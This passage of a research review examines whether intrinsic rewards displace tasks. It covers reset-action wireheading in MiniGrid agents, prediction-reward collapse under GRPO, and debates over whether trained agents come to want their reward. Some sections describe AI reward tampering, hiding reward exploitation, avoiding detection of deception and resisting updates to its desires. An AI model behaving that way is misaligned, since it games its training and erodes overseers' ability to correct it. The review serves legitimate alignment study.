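- The need to open falls to 0 when the agent opens or closes a door. In KeyCorridor, only opening the door that was locked at the start counts.

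All three needs also grow by a fixed amount at every step. As in Metoyer's later search for drives, the intrinsic reward is the drop in the total drive D, which here is the sum of the squared needs. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Ignoring growth, picking up the key at that point gives a reward of 0.25, and a new view gives 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, a first step on which nothing else happens gives a reward of about −0.019.

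Over an episode of T steps, the undiscounted rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. With discounting, the return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T.

The drive D is never negative, so no policy can earn more than D₀ = 0.75 from its needs. This limit holds for an agent that repeatedly drops and picks up the key, and for one that resets its needs directly, because a reset only moves D to 0. An agent that fails at the task gets no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75.

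Solving DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, gives a discounted task return of about 0.83. But the needs grow while the agent solves the task, and the intrinsic return can become negative, so the ceiling alone does not prove that solving is best. The theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't prove it either, because this reward lacks the discount factor on the new state and the drive need not be 0 at the end.

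Metoyer therefore computed the returns directly. For each task, Metoyer used a search to find the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts, then replayed it in the real environment with all three needs. In the settings where agents could reset their needs, the best solving route returned at least 1.46 on every layout, nearly twice the ceiling. The margin was smallest in a version of DoorKey without a reset, where the needs grew by 1/20 per step. There the shortest route returned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. Solving beat the ceiling on all of them once Metoyer let the agent take a detour to drop the key and pick it up again.

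Metoyer ran this check after the experiments. It also treats the whole layout as known, while the agents see only a seven-by-seven area of squares at a time.

### Two solved runs out of 80

MiniGrid agents have a "done" action that does nothing in these tasks. In half the runs, Metoyer made this action set all three needs to 0. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps according to the advantage of each action. Many PPO systems normalize the advantages, rescaling them in each batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Metoyer tried DoorKey with and without normalization. Each run lasted 2 million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end.

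| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantages normalized | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The DoorKey rows add up to the totals given earlier, 71 of 80 without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. Resetting barely helped the best policy. In a simplified grid where Metoyer could compute the optimum, it added only 0.012 to the return at the slower growth rate.

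The agents with the reset picked up the key in 73% to 92% of DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. When replayed on the 200 layouts, they collected 93% to 96% of the 0.75 reward available from their needs, but less than half of the total reward they would have earned by taking the best route that solves the task.

The median entropy of their final policies was between 1.84 and 1.94, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven actions. They pressed on 6% to 10% of steps at the slower growth rate and on 19% to 27% at the faster rate, compared with the 14% expected from random choice. Metoyer uses the term "wireheading" in the paper's title and abstract, but in the text prefers a more cautious summary, that PPO failed to learn the task and its policy stayed diffuse.

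Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone. With normalized advantages, these agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, while adding both the needs and the reset lowered it to 1. So the signal that helped most when agents had to earn it was worse than the task reward alone when they could satisfy it themselves. Without normalization, the comparison is uninformative because the task-only agents also failed in all 20 runs.

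Charging for each press restored the task:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps with a press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

An agent that acts at random presses reset about 91 times in a full episode of 640 steps. A penalty of 0.1 per press takes away about 9 units of reward, far more than the needs can give, while a penalty of 0.01 takes away about 0.9, roughly what the needs give. With the 0.1 penalty, agents still learned more slowly than agents without a reset action.

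### Farming at a loss

Some agents without a reset also failed. In the nine unsolved runs in the third row of the DoorKey results, the agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This happened more often when the needs grew faster, rising from none of 20 runs at a rate of 1/160 to 18 of 20 at 1/30.

These agents did poorly even on the intrinsic reward. At a growth rate of 1/20, they earned between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because handling the key relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. This is better than doing nothing, which leaves all three needs at 1 and earns 0.75 − 3 = −2.25, but much worse than solving the task.

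In KeyCorridor, agents farmed early in training, picking up the key many times per episode, but later stopped. Farming also disappeared from DoorKey when Metoyer turned off normalization. However, agents without normalization farmed an unlimited bonus in all 20 runs, so turning it off is not a general remedy.

### Why a learner might settle there

In Metoyer's logs, 79 of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset action reached the goal at some point, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. The logs therefore do not support the simplest explanation for these agents, which is that they find the signal first and never discover the goal, like the corridor robot that meets the lamp before the exit. Of the 77 that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before they declined. The other 70 reached the goal by chance and did not learn from it.

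Metoyer tested the explanation for farming directly by starting agents in the room with the goal early in training. This should have reduced farming if it took hold only because agents found the goal too late, but agents farmed in 10 of 20 runs with the head start and 9 of 20 without it.

Metoyer offers another possible explanation for the reset failures, but it is untested. A policy that acts almost at random already presses often enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75, so it can learn little more from the intrinsic reward than when to press. Each press also has an immediate effect, while the goal reward is rare, so after normalization the signal from presses may outweigh the signal from the occasional success.

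The last part of this account has two problems. First, at the slower growth rate, a press seven steps after the previous one earns only about 0.004, compared with nearly 1 for reaching the goal quickly. Normalization would enlarge such small differences mainly in batches that contain neither a success nor an episode's first press, which can earn 0.75. Second, the failures also occurred without normalization. In those runs, the reset may remove the guidance that the needs provide and leave agents with a task they cannot learn from the task reward alone. But with normalization, agents that never had the guidance solved 11 of 20 runs, so losing it cannot explain why agents with the reset solved only 1.

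Two theoretical results make such failures less surprising. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves that the gradient of the expected task return approaches zero as task rewards become rarer. An algorithm that follows the gradient of a combined reward will then be guided mostly by the intrinsic part. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a learner that trains on the true reward and can produce good, mediocre or bad outputs. For some starting policies, its expected reward never reaches that of the mediocre output, even though the learner could represent a policy that almost always chooses the good one. Neither result shows that this happened to Metoyer's agents.

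Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before the relevant experiments, and 9 failed, which is a reason to be cautious about any explanation. The failures included a formula for how often agents would farm, the claim that needs that grow back speed up learning, and the claim that farming would carry over to KeyCorridor. Metoyer also predicted that agents would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and solve about 3 of 20 runs, but they solved all 20. The main prediction, that the reset would displace the task, held in every setting tested.

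### A small reward that training enlarges

Metoyer speculated that a similar failure might occur in language models trained with GRPO. Wang (2026) had already reported a related failure in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise would not retreat to a dark room where nothing happens.

Wang trained Qwen3 models on text-based simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success. The models also predicted features of their next observation, and at each step they received 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy. These prediction rewards add up to between −0.1 and 0.1 over an episode, so their totals can differ by at most 0.2 between two policies. Ignoring a small penalty for invalid actions, a policy therefore cannot be optimal if its success rate is more than two percentage points below the highest achievable.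 The shaping theorem does not apply, because the potential depends on the model's own predictions.

GRPO rescales these rewards by dividing by the standard deviation within each group of attempts. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 for prediction. Their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and would be the same if the rewards were ten times smaller. If one of the other attempts instead succeeds and earns 10, the failure that earned 0.1 has an advantage only 0.02 higher than the other failures. As long as failures are common, training pushes the model towards predictable situations, which leads to more failures.

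With this reward, the success rate of the four-billion-parameter model fell to 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without it. The model stayed in familiar states until time ran out, and its predictions became perfect. Removing only the division by the standard deviation gave a success rate of 51.6%. Removing the division after the model had collapsed did not restore its performance. Smaller and larger models also collapsed.

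The same prediction reward did not cause a collapse under PPO, RLOO or REINFORCE++, though Wang ran each algorithm only once. REINFORCE++ also normalizes, but over a whole batch instead of a group of attempts. So Metoyer's failures under PPO and Wang's under GRPO may have different causes. Wang's GRPO learner no longer maximizes the sum of rewards to which the limit of 0.1 applies.

Wang also used the prediction signal as an auxiliary task, with no reward for accuracy. This raised the four-billion-parameter model's average success from 44% to 60% in a larger final test. Random or shuffled prediction targets worked at least as well, so the benefit did not come from information about the world in the targets. With the eight-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on the true targets collapsed, even though accuracy was not rewarded.

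Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on text versions of small safety tasks. The models settled on strategies that brought early reward before they discovered the safe policy, and encouraging them more strongly to act randomly did not solve this. Metoyer considers this work the closest parallel to the reset failures. But in at least one of the tasks, the shortcut also earns more of the reward the models train on, so it is a case of sense 1.

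### How far a correction restores behaviour

Most studies of exploration bonuses report only scores. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured how bonuses change what agents do, and whether GRM, which takes each bonus back later in the episode, reduces the change. They trained PPO agents on five MiniGrid maps with three bonuses, each with and without GRM, in ten runs per combination. One bonus rewarded rarely visited states, one rewarded randomness in the agent's choice of actions, and one rewarded failed predictions.

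Their measure compares the squares on which two agents spend their time:

divergence = (1/N) Σ |S − S′|.

S and S′ are the numbers of steps that the two agents spend on a square, the sum covers all squares, and N is the length of the simulation, 5,000 steps. Agents that divide their time identically score 0, and agents that never use the same squares score 2. Half the score is the share of time that one agent would have to move to other squares to match the other. The table shows the average divergence from agents trained without a bonus, first without and then with GRM:

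| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare states | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Random actions | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Failed predictions | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

GRM reduced the divergence in 5 of the 12 cases. The average divergence over all 12 was 0.59 without it and 0.60 with it. The correction helped most on the map with two coloured doors, where agents rewarded for random actions had learned to ignore the blue door.

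A bonus can lead to a high divergence without doing harm. The agents without a bonus failed in 2 of 10 runs on both the small DoorKey map and the map with coloured doors, and they often took an inefficient route in the empty room. Some agents with a bonus had a high divergence because they had learned a better route. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also do not report the divergence between separate runs without a bonus, so it is unclear how much of each figure is ordinary variation.

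The task results were mixed as well. On a larger DoorKey map, only agents rewarded for rare states learned the task, in 4 of 10 runs without GRM and 6 of 10 with it. In the four rooms, nearly every bonus lowered the average task reward. Heatmaps of one layout show that agents with the corrected rare-state bonus explored three rooms and rarely went near the goal. Part of that difference may come from the size of the bonus, because the researchers tuned it separately and gave these agents a weight of 0.05 instead of 1.

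They suggest that training was too short for the guarantee to take effect. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how long training lasted, but multiplying the stated settings gives about 2 million steps per run.

### What the theorems leave open

A theorem about optimal policies compares the returns of policies but does not determine which of them an algorithm will reach, or how soon. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes this explicit for potential-based shaping and notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. To predict what an agent will do, a designer also needs to know how the algorithm explores, how it rescales rewards and how often it encounters the task reward.

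The guarantees still matter, because better learning helps only if the best policy does the task. In Metoyer's tasks, a learner that came closer to the optimum would solve them, and PPO did solve them once each press carried a modest penalty. If an agent's reward makes the shortcut optimal, a similar penalty would help only if it changed which policy is best.

One clear counterexample in a small environment is enough to show that limiting an intrinsic reward does not by itself protect the task, but it is little evidence of how often such failures occur elsewhere. Metoyer used two grid tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, and *Minding Motivation* used the same algorithm on similar maps. Wang's experiments involve larger models and several algorithms, but only one model family and one kind of prediction signal. Metoyer's reset was also available at every step, which few real systems would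 allow. Apart from normalization, Metoyer hardly varied PPO's settings. The most important untested setting is the strength of PPO's incentive to keep the policy random, since the agents that failed stayed almost as random as possible.

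## Whether a trained agent comes to want the signal itself

Metoyer's agents failed at the task because of a reset action, but they acted almost at random, so their behavior isn't evidence that they wanted what the action gave them. To want a signal, in sense 3, an agent has to represent it and choose actions by predicting their effect on it. Researchers disagree about whether training on a reward tends to produce agents that want the reward. They mostly argue about rewards in general, but their arguments apply to intrinsic rewards too.

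### Turner's argument

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training will not usually make reward an agent's main goal. The argument has four steps:

1. Reward affects an agent only through the learning rule, which strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action.
2. Early in training, those computations concern things in the world, such as a lamp or an exit, and not reward.
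3. Training can strengthen the thought "this will bring reward" only if the agent already has that thought and acts on it.
4. By the time an agent can think about its own reward, it has other goals. It will use them to decide whether to seek more reward, and it may refuse if the reward would change them.

A simple policy-gradient rule illustrates the first step. Suppose the corridor robot in room B can either press the lamp switch or go right, and presses with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a policy parameter. After a press, the rule adds α × return × (1 − p) to θ. With α = 1, p = 0.5 and a return of 0.05, θ rises from 0 to 0.025 and p from 0.5 to about 0.506. The bonus determines only the size of the change. The robot can become good at collecting the bonus without representing it, because the policy never receives it as an input.

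Turner later clarified that the essay is about algorithms of this kind, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the world.

### Where the argument may fail

The second step is doubtful for an agent that learned about rewards before it received any. A language model is pretrained on text about training, graders and rewards, so even the first reinforcement learning updates can strengthen a thought about the grader.

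An agent's past rewards also cannot show that it values something other than reward, because an agent that likes receiving reward, whatever the source, fits every possible history of rewards. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to control future brain-like AI systems, makes this point in *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*.

The fourth step is weakest if pursuing reward keeps earning slightly more reward than pursuing any other goal. When people rate an agent's work, an agent that figures out what will please the raters can nearly always score a little higher than one that only tries to do the work well, so training keeps favouring the first agent. A defender of Turner can answer that a small advantage may not decide the outcome, because learning algorithms also favour some policies for other reasons, such as simplicity.

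The fourth step also depends on incomplete exploration. If an agent has unlimited time and tries everything in a finite environment, most reinforcement learning algorithms end with a policy that maximizes reward, including by tampering if that increases reward. But a capable agent can leave some things untried on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted.

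Agents that plan with a learned model of their own rewards are the hardest case. Their programmers make them choose actions by predicted reward, so training does not have to teach them to consider it. If the predictions are accurate, the highest-rated plan may be to tamper with the mechanism that computes the reward. People also plan important decisions, and many say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfect life. They may want something other than reward, or they may estimate future reward badly because the distress of the family they would leave behind is more vivid to them than years of simulated pleasure.

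### Learned values as desires

Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even a planning agent is generally not trying to maximize its reward signal. The agent cannot apply the real reward function to a plan it has only imagined, so it has to judge the plan by its learned estimates of reward and value, which Byrnes calls its desires.

He describes the whole system as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. If the agent assigns 10 points to an outcome that then brings a reward of −5, the demon makes that outcome less desirable. In reinforcement learning terms, the demon is the temporal-difference update. It doesn't understand the world, so it adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about. The agent and demon together maximize reward as a system, while the agent alone pursues its current desires.

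An agent that knows about its reward signal may also come to want the signal itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, which makes an agent want more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, which makes reward the only thing it cares about. He thinks that nearly all people have at most the weak drive. One reason is that credit goes mainly to events just before an unexpected reward. Another is a principle he calls "finders keepers". Once one desire predicts a reward well, there are no prediction errors left to produce a second desire.

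The corridor robot can show this in numbers. Suppose it predicts the lamp bonus as

w₁ × (the light changes) + w₂ × (the bonus count rises),

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Both weights start at 0, and the robot divides each error equally between the events it has noticed. If it notices only the light at first, w₁ rises to 0.05. When it later discovers the bonus count, the prediction is already correct, so w₂ stays at 0. If it notices both events from the start, each weight rises to 0.025. Only the second robot would see any value in raising the count in the dark.

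Curiosity bonuses may offer less of this protection because they shrink as the agent learns. If the lamp stops earning a bonus once it is familiar, the errors return and w₁ falls. But unfamiliarity continues to predict the bonus across objects. On Byrnes's account, an agent that can represent unfamiliarity could therefore come to desire it, though this differs from desiring the bonus count.

### Updating desires too much or too little

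In *Perils*, Byrnes describes a dilemma. If an agent's desires follow a flawed reward too closely, the agent will exploit the flaws, for instance by forcing people to give it good ratings. If the reward stops updating the agent's desires, the agent keeps the ones it has already formed, which may depend on the order of its experiences or even on a random seed. It must also apply them to situations no one foresaw, with no further reward to correct how it interprets them.

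Byrnes argues that designers should prevent updates that make an agent value a plan to hack its own reward system, even if those updates make its predictions more accurate.

He considers it too crude to stop all updates after a fixed time, because the agent may never have held the intended desire. For example, an agent might learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, since people show annoyance only when they notice. He finds selective updating more promising and suggests that human compassion works this way. When others are present, people learn what compassion responds to, and the brain does not revise those lessons when no one is there. He offers no general solution.

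The dilemma also applies to a designer who switches off an intrinsic reward. Doing so changes future updates but leaves existing desires in place. Suppose the corridor robot has learned to press the lamp switch for a bonus of 0.05, with γ = 0.9, and estimates the return from pressing at 0.5. The designer then removes the bonus but lets the robot keep learning with a step size of 0.5. The first press gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, and each press lowers the estimate by 5%. After 45 presses, about a tenth of the original estimate remains. If the designer turns off learning and the bonus at the same time, the estimate stays at 0.5 and the robot keeps pressing the switch.

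An agent with enough foresight might try to stop updates that would change its desires, because losing a desire usually means getting less of what it now wants. Byrnes considers this tendency strong but not inevitable. People resist brainwashing, yet they often welcome changes in their tastes as they get older.

An agent may still behave curiously after its intrinsic reward is switched off, even if it continues to learn. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, Byrnes imagines an AI system that is trying to invent a better solar cell. It may seek out surprises because it has learned that they help with inventions. Its curiosity is then a means to the task and lasts only as long as it is useful.

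It is also hard to know when to remove the curiosity reward. The agent may never learn enough to do the task if designers remove it too early, but may pursue curiosity at the expense of everything else if they wait too long. Byrnes gives the extreme example of an AI that covers the Earth with computers to calculate digits of π. He worries that designers may have to find the right moment by trial and error, which is dangerous if the agents they test can deceive them.

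### The example of human curiosity

Human curiosity suggests that a learning aid can become an end in itself. Curiosity may have evolved because animals that explored were better at finding food, avoiding danger and reproducing. Yet people study distant galaxies and dead languages with no such benefit in mind, and many would say they value the knowledge for its own sake.

The analogy with evolution is weak. Evolution never removed the curiosity reward, so people provide no evidence about what remains after a designer removes one. The brain also receives no task reward for the number of its descendants. It learns from stand-ins such as hunger, pain, curiosity and social drives, whereas an engineered agent can receive the task reward directly and estimate it separately from the intrinsic reward.

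A curious person typically wants to find something out, not to raise some signal in the brain. Human curiosity is therefore better evidence that learners come to value what a reward tracks than that they come to value the reward itself. But researchers dispute how much of human motivation comes from reward learning.

### Curiosity and empowerment as temporary aids

Byrnes expects that advanced AI systems will need a curiosity reward early in training, when they know nothing about the world, and that designers can probably turn it off later. He doubts curiosity alone would be enough, because an agent might ignore people and technology and spend eternity studying the ever more complicated patterns that some simple mathematical rules generate. He therefore suggests adding a drive to pay attention to certain things, as newborn babies appear to pay attention to faces and speech.

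Others prefer to reward empowerment, an agent's influence over its future. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that curiosity and fun derive from it, though sexual attraction and empathy do not. Supporters say that an agent seeking influence would attend to people and tools without a separate drive, because these offer the most influence. They also point out that a baby hears speech all day, so any good learner would model it. In their view, built-in detectors for faces or voices only speed up this learning.

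When outcomes are certain, one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results an agent can bring about. The robot can go left, go right or change the lamp in room B, so its empowerment there is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Rooms A and C offer two results each, which gives 1 bit. The robot can affect nothing after it exits, because the episode is over. A robot rewarded only for empowerment would therefore stay in room B. Random pictures on a television would not attract it, since it cannot influence them, but in Viteri and colleagues' alarm problem empowerment still favoured a display that taught the agent nothing.

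Both sides agree that these rewards should help an agent get started but should not be its final goal. Byrnes thinks turning curiosity off would eventually make an intelligent agent more capable. A more pessimistic view is that as an agent grows more powerful, its drive for influence will overwhelm any other goal its designers give it. Removing the reward would not fully solve this, because influence and knowledge are useful for almost any goal. This also makes curious or power-seeking behaviour hard to interpret, since an agent may pursue knowledge or influence for its own sake or as a means to something else. These positions rest mostly on reasoning and analogies with infants.

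### What each design leaves in the network

A potential-based term remains in the value estimates after training, but it does not affect the agent's choices because it shifts the estimates equally for every action in a state. A planning agent may also learn a model of the shaped reward. In the earlier example with states A and B, this model predicts 0.45 for entering B and −0.5 for leaving. These cancel only if the planner counts both. A planner in A that looked only one step ahead would count a gain of 0.45 unrelated to the task. Reusing the learned reward model in a different planner could therefore lead the agent to pursue a shaping term that had been harmless.

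An auxiliary task can leave a detailed representation of the signal in the trained network. UNREAL's network can still estimate future pixel changes, which meets half of the definition of sense 3, but the agent never acts on these estimates. The designer can delete the output layer that produces them without changing the task policy. The shared features would remain, and they may make it easier for the agent to learn to pursue pixel changes if it is later rewarded for them.

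A random network distillation agent with two value heads is different, because the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards both train its single policy. Deleting the intrinsic value head after training removes the prediction of the intrinsic reward but leaves a policy that has learned to collect it.

With a separate exploration policy, most of what is learned from the bonus is stored in a network that the designer can discard. But if training penalizes the task policy for differing from the exploration policy, the task policy may copy the habit of pressing the lamp switch without ever having received a bonus. An agent's habit of collecting the signal is therefore poor evidence that the agent wants it.

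### Tests for habit and desire

Researchers who study animals distinguish purposeful actions from habits by making the outcome less valuable. An animal that was acting for the outcome then stops, while one acting out of habit continues. The same test can work on an artificial agent if its weights are frozen, because further training would eventually change a habit too.

Suppose three robots press the lamp switch all day. One does so from habit, one wants changing light and one wants a higher bonus count, which it can read on a display. If they understand each change to the room, we would expect the following:

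| Change | Habit | Wants changing light | Wants a higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp breaks | Keeps pressing | Looks for another source of changing light | Looks for another way to raise the count |
| The lamp works but the count stays fixed | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing | Stops pressing |
| A button raises the count in the dark | Ignores the button | Ignores the button | Presses the button |
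| A heavy door blocks the switch | Fails to adapt, unless it has a habit for doors | Opens the door if the light is worth the effort | Opens the door if the bonus is worth the effort |

Putting the signal in conflict with the task can test which one an agent prioritizes, but it may not reveal why. *Measuring Reward-Seeking*, discussed below, describes a 2022 experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. An observer who never moved the coin would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to collect it. Moving the coin shows only that the agent doesn't pursue it, not whether running right is a goal or a habit.

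Raising the cost measures how strong a motive is. In one common procedure, an animal has to respond 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times for each reward, and researchers record when it gives up. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, adapted this idea to reinforcement learning agents. They placed a tall agent and a short agent in a simulated orchard. The tall agent could eat any fruit. The short one could digest only yellow fruit and needed help to get it from trees. The tall agent trained on the reward

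r′ = r_tall − β max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0),

where r is an agent's reward from fruit and r̃ a running total in which older rewards count for less. The second part is an intrinsic reward that penalizes the tall agent for getting too far ahead. If it is ahead by 4, it loses 3 per step with β = 0.75 but only 1 with β = 0.25.

The researchers then froze the weights and made helping harder by widening a desert between the red and the yellow fruit. Deserts were up to 15 squares wide in training and up to 20 in the test. The agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5 as the desert grew. The agent with β = 0.25 stopped helping altogether once it became harder.

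This is one of the closest available tests of how an intrinsic reward affects what a trained agent will sacrifice. But a larger β makes helping worthwhile even at a greater sacrifice, so any agent that had learned its reward well should show the same pattern, whether or not it represented the signal. Mao and colleagues did not test a behaviour unrelated to helping, and they acknowledge that the agents may simply have been inflexible. They doubt that the tall agents would act differently if the short agent were gone, and unchanged behaviour would suggest habit. The researchers also wanted the agents to help, so this intrinsic reward was more than a learning signal.

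### Recent experiments on reward-seeking

Recent experiments with language models mostly concern the scores that graders give for tasks, not intrinsic rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model a reward-seeker if it targets its grader's judgments instead of the behaviour its designers intended. During training, several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what a grader would reward, without special prompting. This suggests that they represent the grader, but a model can reason this way without acting on its conclusions.

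The researchers test whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks, which imply opposite things about what the grader prefers. Both copies then do the same task, and the difference in their behaviour shows how strongly the model follows what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI explains that telling a model about the grader in a prompt would be unreliable because the model may not believe it.

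This comes closer to sense 3 than counting how often a model earns a reward, because a new belief about the grader would not change a pure habit. It doesn't show whether the model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) lists measuring such instrumental reward-seeking as an unsolved problem. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, so evidence that a model cares about scores may not show that it cares about reward in particular. Giving a similar pair of models opposite beliefs about what a curiosity bonus rewards would test an intrinsic signal directly.

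*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) let models grade their own work. When the grades determined the reward, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. When the models graded themselves but training ignored the grades, they were overconfident but did not inflate their grades further. The grades changed behaviour only when they entered the reward, which is a reason to keep such signals out of the reward. But Turner's first step is enough to explain the inflated grades, since training strengthens whatever produces a high grade, so this result doesn't show that the models wanted high grades.

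Researchers can also test their methods on a model trained to have a known motive. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits systematic errors in the reward models used to train chatbots and hides that it does so. The researchers trained it to behave this way, so it is evidence that a model can have such an objective, but not that ordinary training produces one. A similar model that secretly pursued novelty or its own certainty would let researchers check whether their tests can detect a desire for an intrinsic reward.
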